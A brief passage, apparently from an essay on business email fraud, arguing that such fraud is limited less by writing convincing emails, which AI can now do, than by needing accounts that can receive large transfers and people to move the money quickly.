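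The compounds are more useful as evidence about what happens after the employee pays. A gang that takes $500,000 in one transfer needs an account that can receive that much without being blocked immediately, and someone who can move the money before the company notices. These requirements limited business email fraud long before AI could write the emails.
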